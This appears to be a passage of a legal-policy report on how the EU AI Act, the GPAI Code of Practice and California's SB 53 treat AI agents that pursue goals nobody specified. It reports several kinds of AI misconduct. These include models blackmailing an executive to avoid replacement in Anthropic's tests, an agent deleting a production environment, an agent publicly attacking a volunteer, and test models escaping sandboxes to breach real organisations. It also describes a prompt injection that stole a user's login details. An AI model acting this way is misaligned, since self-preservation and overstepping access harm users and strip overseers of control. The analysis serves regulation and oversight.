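But the text ties only the use of the system to its purpose, not the system's behaviour. The warehouse company is still using the agent to buy goods, as the instructions describe, when the agent starts ranking workers in the course of that use. On this reading, step (a) covers any harm that normal use may cause, whatever goal produced it. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a provider could exclude a defect from its analysis on the grounds that it was unintended. Recital 65 also supports this reading, since it includes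 risks that arise from a system's interaction with its environment.

The rules on misuse help less. The draft standard repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose because of human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose a supplier's agent offers the purchasing agent a discount for faster unloading, and the purchasing agent then begins to rank workers. The interaction makes this look like misuse under the Act. If the purchasing agent begins ranking workers without any such prompt, neither condition is met, although the workers are no better off. Even in the first case, a provider could object that nobody used the agent to rank workers.

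Foreseeability is the harder question. A provider cannot list a goal that nobody has thought of, and the word "reasonably" means it does not have to imagine everything. But product safety does not require a manufacturer to predict the exact accident. A toy maker needs to know that small children put small parts in their mouths, but not which child will swallow which part.

Whether a provider can foresee a danger therefore depends largely on how generally the danger is described. "The agent will rank temporary workers by unloading speed" is probably too specific for anyone to have foreseen. "The agent may do something unexpected" is certainly foreseeable, but too vague to suggest any control. A provider can foresee and act on a description between these two, such as "the agent may pursue low costs by means other than purchasing, with any data and tools it can reach", for instance by keeping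 the agent away from staff records.

Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or through adequate technical information. A provider could also argue that this excludes unwanted goals if no known method prevents a model from acquiring them. That reading would perversely let providers leave out the dangers that engineers understand least, even from the final judgement on the remaining risk. But the article also covers risks that can be mitigated without being eliminated, and a provider that cannot prevent a goal can still limit permissions, require approval for certain actions and warn customers what to watch for.

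Under step (c), once monitoring shows that the agent ranks workers, the provider has to evaluate that risk even if nobody could have foreseen it. The provider probably has to address the risk too, although step (d) literally requires measures only against risks from step (a). The process is continuous, so a risk that monitoring reveals is "known" in the next round and belongs in step (a). Workers are exposed to it in the meantime.

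### Evidence that makes emergent goals foreseeable

Published experiments have weakened the claim that nobody could expect such goals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the altered model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a lesson on security.

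Nobody had trained the model to be hostile, so the result is directly relevant to companies that fine-tune a model for one narrow job. It is weaker evidence of a goal in the usual sense, because the model answered questions and did not pursue anything over time, and the researchers had picked the eight questions because they brought out interesting answers.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested how 16 models from several developers acted in invented companies, where each could read and send email and had a harmless business task. In one scenario, a model learned that the company would soon replace it and found compromising information about the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models did so even when the replacement would not have interfered with their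 assigned task. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced it but did not eliminate it.

These percentages do not estimate how often an agent in a real office would behave this way, because the researchers built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic reported no such case from actual use at the time. The experiment does not need to be typical to matter for Article 9, because it shows that an agent running on a model companies could buy can be given an ordinary task and act as if it had another aim.

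Reports from actual use have followed, and Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) describe several in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, including two that may involve unwanted goals. In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, which led to a 13-hour regional outage at Amazon's cloud service. In February 2026 a volunteer on a software project rejected a contribution from an agent built with the software OpenClaw, and the agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer.

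The Kiro case may not involve a new goal, since an agent can choose a disastrous means to the end it was given. The OpenClaw case looks more like one, because attacking a volunteer is not an obvious way to contribute software, though outsiders can't easily tell how much the agent's owner had encouraged it. Two incidents can't show how often this happens, but they make it harder to dismiss the experiments as something that happens only in laboratories.

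A provider might still appeal to the draft standard's definition of the state of the art, which bears on whether a system is suitable for release. According to a note in the draft, the state of the art does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. But the note concerns good practice in technology, such as which safeguards a provider can be expected to install, not whether the provider knows about a hazard. A manufacturer who has read that a material catches fire cannot call a fire unforeseeable because fireproofing is still at the research stage.

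By late 2026, therefore, the provider of a high-risk agent can hardly treat emergent goals in general as unforeseeable, though it may still be true that the provider could not have foreseen a particular one. A real dispute would probably be about whether the provider had described the general danger concretely enough to control it.

### Estimating the risk of a goal nobody has seen

The Act's definition also requires a probability, and for rare behaviour a provider will struggle to supply one. Suppose the provider runs the purchasing agent through *n* independent test tasks and never sees it pursue a goal of its own. If the true probability per task is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The provider can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. For small *p* this gives a simple upper limit:

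*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

An agent that passes 300 tests without acting on an unwanted goal could still act on one in as many as 1% of tasks. At 200 tasks a day, that could mean twice a day. To lower that limit to one in 100,000 tasks, or about once in 500 days, the provider would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

Even these figures are valid only if the tests resemble later use. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose. A test suite for a purchasing agent will therefore consist mostly of purchases. A million simulated orders will not reveal an unwanted goal that appears only when the agent gets access to a shift calendar.

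Gardhouse and Oueslati see a similar weakness in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Accuracy requires a correct answer, which many open-ended tasks lack. Robustness would suit agents better, but in their view the Act focuses on technical backups and misses subtler failures, such as objectives that shift gradually.

Severity is easier to work with than probability. The provider may not know what the agent will try to do, but it knows which accounts, records and machines the agent can reach. It can reduce the possible harm by restricting that access, without estimating how likely any particular goal is. The definition allows this because risk combines probability and severity. However, a file that lists a precise probability of zero will look more reassuring than one in which the provider says it does not know the probability.

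### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The EU addresses the most capable models more directly. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies to models with systemic risk, usually those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider that signs the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

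METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines loss of control in a sample safety framework based on the Code as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. A provider must therefore consider unwanted goals explicitly, and cannot avoid doing so by calling them unforeseeable.

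The Code's appendix lists what a provider should examine as possible sources of systemic risk. The entries in the table concern goals and autonomy.

| Source of risk | Relevant entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | Operating autonomously, learning new tasks, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, replicating or improving itself |
| Propensities: what the model tends to do | Misalignment with human intent or values, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, power-seeking, lawlessness, colluding with other AI systems |
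| Affordances and conditions of use | Access to tools, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI models and systems |

The entries on propensities have no counterpart in Article 9. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists misalignment with human intent alongside more familiar faults such as discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. A model can have such a tendency before anyone has decided what to use it for, so the assessment need not start from an intended purpose.

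The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* cites the Code's entries on autonomous operation, long-term planning, tools, oversight and interaction with other AI as relevant to agents, but none from its list of propensities. The Commission presents these entries as examples and calls its views on agents preliminary, so the omission has no legal effect. Still, a provider that used the examples as a checklist would examine how independently its model can act and might overlook what the model tends to pursue.

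According to CSET, the Code requires a provider to repeat its assessment and mitigation until every identified risk is acceptable, but largely lets the provider decide what "acceptable" means, as in the draft standard for systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to explain what adequate protection against loss of control looks like for agents. They also ask how far a provider must consider the "foreseeable" integration of its model into other companies' agents. The question of what is foreseeable therefore arises for models too, because a provider that must assess loss of control still has to decide which agents to consider.

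Interactions between agents can also cause harm when no single output is harmful. Two agents from different companies might each make sensible requests that together push a warehouse into unsafe working hours. The Code recognises this kind of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on how to reduce the risk or on whether the model's provider is responsible for doing so.

The shift rankings would probably not qualify as loss of control in any case, because the warehouse company can still change the agent's instruction or switch it off, though it hasn't noticed that it should. One warehouse also would not have the large-scale effect that the Act requires for a systemic risk. According to *Recital 110*, systemic risk grows with a model's reach and depends on its autonomy and access to tools, so that could change if thousands of companies ran agents with the same tendency. The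 Code deals best with the extreme case of a system that people cannot stop, and less well with one that they could stop but have no reason to suspect.

### Harm and control in California's SB 53

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, instead defines a model's dangerous conduct together with a scale of harm. It has two main terms, one for planning and one for reporting.

| | Catastrophic risk | Critical safety incident |
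|---|---|---|
| Function | Large developers must explain in a published framework how they assess and manage it | Frontier developers must report it to the state |
| Conduct or event | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user | Theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring |
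| Scale | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | One death or bodily injury for weights and for loss of control; no injury for deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | None for a single event | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

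Neither term requires anyone to establish what goal the model had. An investigator can ask whether the model evaded control or deceived its developer, which is easier to find out than why it did so. But a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a developer could make much the same argument about unknown goals as a provider could under Article 9.

The two thresholds differ widely. A model that escapes its user's control and could injure at most ten people poses no catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the developer need not plan for that danger in its framework. But if the model injures one person, the developer must report a critical safety incident. Deception is the only entry that can require a report before any harm has occurred, and it does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion matters for the testing incidents of 2026, described in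 a later section.

The AI Act has a similar mismatch between planning and reporting. Its definition of a serious incident, which the draft risk standard reproduces, includes serious harm to property or the environment. Article 9 requires providers to look for these harms only if people are also at risk, so a provider may have to report damage that it had no duty to look for. The European list also has no equivalent of the Californian entry on deception. If an AI system misled its provider for months without causing any of the listed harms, this would not count as a serious incident, although the provider would surely want to know about it.

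SB 53 would not cover the purchasing agent's rankings under either term, because the agent has deceived nobody and unfair shifts cause neither bodily injury nor a billion dollars in damage. The law has no separate category for violations of fundamental rights, which the AI Act covers both in assessing risks beforehand and in reporting incidents afterwards.

### Agents that neither route covers

In the EU, the model inside an agent and the use its provider describes determine whether anyone has to look for emergent goals in the agent.

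| | High-risk use | Any other use |
|---|---|---|
| Model with systemic risk | The agent's provider searches under Article 9, and the model's provider assesses loss of control | Only the model's provider assesses loss of control |
| Smaller model | Only the agent's provider searches, under Article 9 | Nobody has a specific duty to search |

Some rules still apply to an agent in the last group. The Commission points out that the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities cover every agent, and that providers of agents that talk to people or generate content must meet the transparency rules. Data protection and liability law may also apply. None of these rules requires a provider to assess in advance whether the agent might pursue a goal nobody specified.

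Many ordinary business agents are used for purposes that the Act does not list. Nannini and colleagues associate coding, marketing and research agents mainly with transparency duties and with laws other than the AI Act. The agents in the Kiro and OpenClaw incidents were both working on software. These real cases help make emergent goals foreseeable, but Article 9 would usually not require anyone to foresee such goals in software work.

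This arrangement can reasonably be defended. Most agents on small models have limited abilities, so a full risk process for each would cost a lot and uncover few risks. The most capable models also undergo an assessment that can benefit every product built on them. The defence is weaker for a small model that works for days with many tools, because the danger then comes largely from what the system can access. Nobody has to assess that danger unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

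The purchasing agent, running on the model with 8 billion parameters, starts in the uncovered group. Its provider describes it as software for buying goods, so Article 9 does not apply, and nobody examines the model for loss of control. When the agent begins to rank workers, it moves towards a listed high-risk use. Article 9 could require someone to search for the kind of goal the agent is pursuing only after this change, when the agent is already pursuing it.

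## 2025 to 2026: Agents without a legal category of their own

The AI Act has no legal category for agents, so its rules apply to an agent only if it meets one of the Act's other definitions. In its answers to companies' questions, the European Commission writes that the definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents".

The Commission starts from the common meaning of "agent", a product that takes in input from its environment, processes it and then carries out actions that may affect the environment, for example by calling a function in another program. Such a product typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually has an interface, which makes the product a system. The rules for models therefore apply to the model inside the agent, and the rules for systems apply to the whole product.

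The Commission hedges with "typically" because people use "agent" loosely for different kinds of software. It notes that some people reserve "agentic AI" for setups that combine several agents, but the relation between the two terms is still changing. It calls its views on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office is watching developments and has invited bids for technical work, including evaluating the safety and security of agents.

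The Commission's position seems right, if limited, and its critics mostly accept it. Even an agent without a screen or chat window has to exchange data with the programs it operates, so an agent with no interface at all is hard to imagine.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, put the emphasis slightly differently on 16 April, when she said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, and also through its transparency rules for generative AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The Act attaches few duties to general-purpose AI systems as such, so classifying an agent as one does not settle much about what its provider has to do.

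### Why coverage need not bring duties

The Act's strictest duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. Outside regulated products, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Buying goods, writing software and running advertising campaigns are not on the list. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new law, but only within the eight areas.

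In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which explain how to apply these rules. Under the draft, providers have to assess a system's intended purpose before release. The part on Annex III calls this purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under a listed use. Human involvement makes no difference at that step, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by having a person approve each output.

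Intended purpose is a concept from product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* points out that it is a poor fit for general tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. One could conclude that a general agent is never high-risk, because its provider intends none of the listed uses, or that it is always high-risk, because its provider intends every use. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it was also unsettled whether a provider's own description was enough to keep an agent out of the high-risk class, or whether authorities could look at how customers actually used it.

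### The draft guidelines on general-purpose systems

The draft largely resolves the question against providers of general tools. If a provider markets a system broadly and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

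Suppose two vendors sell identical agent software. One advertises an agent that "runs your back office". The other markets its agent for buying goods and states in every document that customers must not use it for decisions about staff. Under the draft, the back-office agent is high-risk from its release, even if every customer uses it only to order paper, while the buying agent is not, although it could rank workers just as well.

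So a general agent falls under the high-risk rules because it is general, even if it has no listed purpose. The agents that stay outside the rules are those whose providers describe them narrowly, whatever the software can do. Providers therefore benefit from careful wording, and under the draft they are expected to describe an agent's limits consistently, but not to enforce them with technical barriers. A clear exclusion is still somewhat useful to customers, because it shows them where the vendor has not tested the product.

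A vendor might challenge the Commission's reading in court, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", and a provider that fails to rule out a use does not obviously intend it. The Commission's best reply is that the definition refers to the provider's sales materials, so a vendor that advertises an agent for any office task has specified a very wide use.

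Lawyers already disagree about who defines an AI system's intended purpose. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user defines it for a multi-purpose tool, although the firm accepts that the draft in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems. Mayer Brown interprets the same draft to mean that the provider determines the purpose. The Act's definition supports Mayer Brown, but DLA Piper's view fits better with Article 25, under which a customer can become the provider by changing the purpose.

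The Commission accepted comments on the draft guidelines until 23 July 2026. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, still referred to draft guidelines in September, and the Commission had apparently not adopted them by early December.

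### Setups made of several agents

The draft also covers setups in which several agents work together. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from the high-risk class, despite a listed use, if the system does one of four minor jobs:

- performing a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has finished;
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result properly;
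- preparing for an assessment that comes later.

The provider has to document its reasons and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people.

A recruitment company could try to use this exemption by dividing its product into one agent that converts CVs into text, another that removes duplicates and a third that scores candidates. Taken separately, the first two do procedural work. The European Commission would treat all three as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence decisions about individuals, and it names "agentic AI systems" as a case where this applies. Functions that are "genuinely separable" can still be exempt, so a provider might argue that removing duplicates has no effect on the scores.

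This is a sensible rule against avoidance, but it covers only combinations that together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Agents can also combine while running. If the purchasing agent asks another company's staffing agent which workers unload fastest, the two are doing something close to a listed use, but neither provider designed the combination, so the rule does not clearly apply.

The Commission's guidelines on transparency, adopted on 20 July 2026, are more specific about agents. According to Mayer Brown, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider is unsure whether the agent will deal with people, the agent must disclose this by default wherever such contact is reasonably likely. When the purchasing agent emails a salesperson, it should therefore identify itself as an AI acting for the warehouse company. The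 Commission could write this rule without a legal definition of "agent" because the duty depends on contact with people. The workers the agent ranks may never receive a message from it, so the rule might not help them.

### Does ranking workers make the purchasing agent high-risk?

If a vendor had designed the purchasing agent to rank workers, it would clearly be high-risk. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance. The European Commission's *Employment* gives an example very close to the warehouse, in which a logistics company uses a scheduler that ranks workers for each shift by signals such as punctuality and how often they accept shifts. Low-ranked workers get less important shifts, possibly fewer of them, and lower variable pay. The Commission classes this scheduler as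 high-risk and allows it no exemption.

The purchasing agent ranks temporary workers by unloading speed, and the draft includes output speed as part of performance. Temporary staff are covered because the Commission interprets work-related relationships broadly enough to include some self-employed people. The rankings would also count as profiling, since they use personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. An agent that assigned shifts only by who is available or who holds a forklift permit would not fall under the rule on allocating tasks.

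However, the vendor offered the agent for buying goods. Under the draft, a system can be high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose includes a listed use. The purchasing agent can therefore do almost exactly what the Commission's scheduler does without being high-risk.

DLA Piper reads the draft's employment chapter differently, as basing the test on the system's effect on individuals where it is deployed rather than on its stated purpose. That reading would cover the purchasing agent, but it is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that purpose alone decides. The chapter's questions about influence on decisions seem only to separate serious staff tools from trivial ones, not to bring in tools meant for other purposes.

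### Suppliers who are people

The purchasing agent could have been close to the high-risk class even before it ranked any workers, because some suppliers are self-employed individuals, such as a haulier with one lorry. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers the selection of people for work, and the Commission extends this to self-employed people whom a company is considering for a contract.

According to a footnote in the draft, a system that evaluates tenders is not high-risk merely because one of the offers might come from a sole trader, provided it does not in effect select, exclude or evaluate the person instead of the proposal. Comparing two hauliers' prices therefore does not make the agent high-risk. But the agent also keeps notes on who delivers late and reads them before it orders again, and the draft counts reliability and response times as behaviour. It gives the example of a system that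 ranks outside lawyers by response time and by ratings from a company's own legal staff, which falls within point 4(b).

A note that a large freight company is unreliable concerns only a business. The same note about the haulier with one lorry is arguably an evaluation of a person, and it could cost that person most of their income. The vendor could respond that delivery records are business data. The draft partly supports this, because it places a small business owner's credit score outside the rules on natural persons if the system uses only business data. The vendor could also argue that the position of a haulier with many customers is not comparable to a worker's.

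The examples conflict, though the final guidelines may resolve this. Until then, describing an agent as "software for buying goods" is a less reliable way to avoid high-risk classification than it seems. The vendor intends the agent to rate suppliers, so it cannot argue that the agent went beyond its purpose, as it could with the warehouse workers.

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a customer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. Only the change of purpose is relevant to an agent sold for buying goods. The table applies the rule to the purchasing agent, assuming that the high-risk rules, due in December 2027, are already in force.

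| What the vendor's materials describe | How the ranking begins | Is the agent high-risk? | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent for all back-office work, with no clear limits | In any way | Yes, from its release | The vendor |
| An agent for buying goods, with staff decisions clearly excluded | A manager tells the agent to plan shifts | Yes, from that point | The warehouse company |
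| The same | The agent begins by itself, and a manager finds out and lets it continue | Probably | Probably the warehouse company |
| The same | The agent begins by itself, and nobody notices | Probably not, under the draft | The vendor, but of a system that is not high-risk |

It is unclear whether Article 25 applies when the manager lets the ranking continue, because the article requires somebody to modify the purpose and the manager has done nothing. Knowingly keeping an agent that ranks workers looks like a decision to use it for that. In a passage on a different question, the draft also counts an employer's omissions as decisions when they affect the terms of work, which supports this reading.

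If nobody notices, it is hard to identify anyone who changed the purpose. An official could argue that the company's instruction to keep costs low was wide enough to include managing staff. But that instruction has not changed since the agent's first day, when nobody would have called the agent high-risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could usefully cover this case.

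National authorities can review a system's classification, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its product to avoid them. These powers address dishonest or careless providers, but they help less when the provider classified an agent correctly at release and the agent later did something nobody had planned.

The warehouse company did not build the agent, so becoming its provider would be a heavy burden. The Digital Omnibus eased this burden somewhat by amending Article 25(2). As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the original provider must now give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

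A single exclusion can therefore keep the agent out of the high-risk class and free the vendor from helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. This is fair when a manager deliberately misuses the product, but it seems less fair when the agent performs the excluded task on its own, because the warehouse company would then have to document a system whose design only the vendor understands.

### The critics' case

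The Future Society, a think tank, published an early analysis of agents under the AI Act in June 2025. Nannini and colleagues quote its conclusion that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Any standard would fulfil that prediction, because no standard addresses risks fully. Nannini and colleagues also report that the drafting committee has since recognised agents as a distinct challenge. Most of the standards are unfinished, so it is too early to judge the prediction fairly.

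*Regulating AI Agents* builds on that report, and two of its three authors work for The Future Society, so the two are not independent criticisms. Earlier sections covered two of its objections, about unstable risks and measures of accuracy. In a shorter article, Gardhouse and Oueslati set out four other gaps: misuse, oversight, privacy and equity.

On misuse, they object that providers of agents have only general cybersecurity duties. They argue that the attacks the Act lists, such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, do not reflect dangers specific to agents. Their main example of such a danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In one incident, hidden text on a web page made an agent steal its user's login details and send them to an outside server.

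The omission is less serious than it sounds, because the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a hidden instruction fits that description well. The objection is stronger on scope, since the cybersecurity article applies only to high-risk systems. The stolen login details could have belonged to the user of an ordinary browsing agent, which is not in that category.

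Their argument about oversight is stronger. Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system and bring it to a safe state. An agent that places orders may have no such state to return to. If the purchasing agent sends 40 faulty orders in a minute, stopping it prevents further orders but does not cancel those 40. A provider could set spending limits or delay large orders, which would probably limit the damage more than a person watching a screen. Gardhouse and Oueslati similarly want oversight to rely more on logging and software that detects unusual behaviour.

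On privacy, they argue that the Act's data rules assume a finite set of data that the provider can check before release, whereas an agent keeps collecting data. The purchasing agent, for example, gathered delivery times to judge suppliers and could later use them to judge the workers who unloaded the goods. On equity, they point out that the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment does not cover private employment systems. A private warehouse that ranks its workers would therefore not have to carry one out, even if the agent were high-risk.

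None of these objections depends on the missing definition. Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. They ask for standards that explicitly cover agents and for guidance from the AI Office, both possible under the existing definitions. They also find that the gaps affect agents that are already high-risk, so classifying more agents as high-risk would not be enough.

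Osmond and Jego blame definitions, after comparing eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers. In their view, lawmakers confuse a model's ability with the design of the software around it, describe software as if it thought, and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that an agent differs in structure from other AI because it runs in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result. They add that its intermediate steps are unforeseeable by definition, so rules based on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse cannot work.

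The emphasis on tools and permissions is useful, because these explain better than model size why the purchasing agent could affect the warehouse. But the claim that autonomy has no degrees is too strong. Two agents can run in the same loop and still differ in autonomy if one asks for approval at every step and the other never does. The claim about foreseeability is also too strong, because a provider can foresee a kind of harm without predicting each step towards it.

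They also argue that the Act's roles no longer fit when a company takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a database. But the Act is fairly clear in that case, because the company that builds the agent is the provider of the system. The roles become unclear when the agent's own behaviour moves it into a listed use without any company deciding on the change.

### The case for leaving agents undefined

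Nannini and colleagues' argument for a definition based on function also counts against defining agents, because a definition tied to one design would soon need rewriting. They instead use what an agent does to determine which duties apply to it. For example, a finance agent that processes invoices mainly raises data protection questions, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. They recommend that a provider begin by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects.

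For the purchasing agent, an inventory of affected people and connected systems would be more useful than a label. It would include the self-employed hauliers from the start and show whether the agent could reach staff records. But an agent that writes its own tools can make the inventory outdated overnight, so the provider would have to update it from the agent's logs.

Defining agents would also create a new boundary, and companies would design products to stay outside it. Osmond and Jego, who favour a better definition, point out that if regulators reserved the term for the highest levels of autonomy, a system one level lower would fall outside the definition even though it already plans and acts through tools.

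The argument from neutrality has limits, however. The EU has already made one exception by giving general-purpose models their own chapter when the original rules did not fit them. A law can also address autonomy without defining agents. The criteria for designating models with systemic risk include autonomy and access to tools, and lawmakers could add something similar for systems, such as a duty to assess any software that can spend money or change records without approval. This duty would apply whatever people called the software. It would also cover some simple programs, so it would need a minimum threshold, perhaps an amount of money.

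### Competing definitions

Public bodies have described agents in quite different ways. Osmond and Jego report the wording used by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. The table shows how these two descriptions and three others apply to a thermostat and the purchasing agent.

| Source | What counts | Thermostat | Purchasing agent |
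|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, "AI agent" | Anything automated that senses its surroundings, responds and acts to achieve its goals | Yes, read literally | Yes |
| European Commission, "AI agent" | Something that processes input from its environment and carries out actions that may affect it | Yes, read literally | Yes |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office, "agentic AI" | A language model combined with other tools, which can plan, reason, act and learn | No | Yes |
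| European Data Protection Supervisor, "agentic AI" | A system that coordinates several agents towards a larger goal | No | Only when it directs other agents |
| Osmond and Jego, "agentic AI system" | A system that pursues defined goals in several steps with tools, within its instructions and guardrails | No | Yes, while it stays within its instructions |

If a law used the Data Protection Supervisor's description, the purchasing agent would fall within the category for some jobs and not others, depending on whether it called other agents. Without other limits, the Commission's description and the ISO entry would be too broad, covering a great deal of simple equipment.

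Osmond and Jego's definition has a flaw similar to one in ISO's definition of an AI system. It requires the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so, read strictly, it no longer covers an agent that breaks out of its guardrails. A drafter could avoid the problem by omitting the phrase. The definition also refers to "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, although Osmond and Jego reject degrees of autonomy.

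The OECD has not proposed a separate category either. According to Nannini and colleagues, an OECD paper from February 2026 compares the features in existing definitions of agentic AI with the OECD's definition of an AI system. It recommends distinguishing agentic systems by their autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk class, these criteria would separate the purchasing agent from a simple stock forecast even if both served the same purpose.

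In the United States, NIST has begun work on standards for agents, but its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework does not define them. The framework describes arrangements between people and AI that range from fully manual to fully autonomous, and it relies heavily on testing and evaluation. Osmond and Jego argue that such testing cannot validate agents, because they may take a different path each time. That seems too pessimistic, because a tester can run the purchasing agent many times and check whether the goods arrived, how much they cost and whether the agent opened any staff records, without knowing which steps it would take. The number of runs needed to rule out rare behaviour is a more serious obstacle.

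SC 42 is amending ISO/IEC 22989, which has had an entry for AI agents since 2022. The draft of Amendment 1 adds the term "foundation model" and a passage on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. That passage could help engineers describe the difference between the objectives people set for a system and the goals it actually pursues, which the 2022 entries leave unclear. An engineer could then record the worker rankings as a possible alignment problem, even if the agent's intended purpose, and therefore its class under the AI Act, had not changed. The committee registered a second amendment in October 2025.

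## 2026: Incidents in testing and the limits of "placing on the market"

A vendor sells the purchasing agent, so the AI Act applies to it in some form, whatever its class. In 2026 several AI models reached real organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model at that stage. The answer depends mostly on two phrases, "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and on three exclusions for research and development.

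### What the companies reported

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). In an earlier incident in May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library for the programming language Ruby.

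The models in a single incident can differ in legal status. Stan (2026) wrote in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, took part in the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's later technical report, quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". A flagship is a product or about to become one, but a company may never offer an internal research model to anyone.

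### Two triggers and three exclusions

The table sets out the provisions that decide whether the Act applies.

| Provision | Effect | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market, Article 3(9) and (10) | The Act applies once a company first supplies the product for the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge | Yes | Yes |
| Putting into service, Article 3(11) | The Act applies once a company supplies the product to its first user, or starts to use it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose | Yes | No |
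| Scientific research, Article 2(6) | Excludes products that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development | Yes | Yes |
| Activity before release, Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before the product reaches the market or enters service | Yes | Yes |
| Exception in Article 3(63) | Excludes models in "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market | No | Yes |

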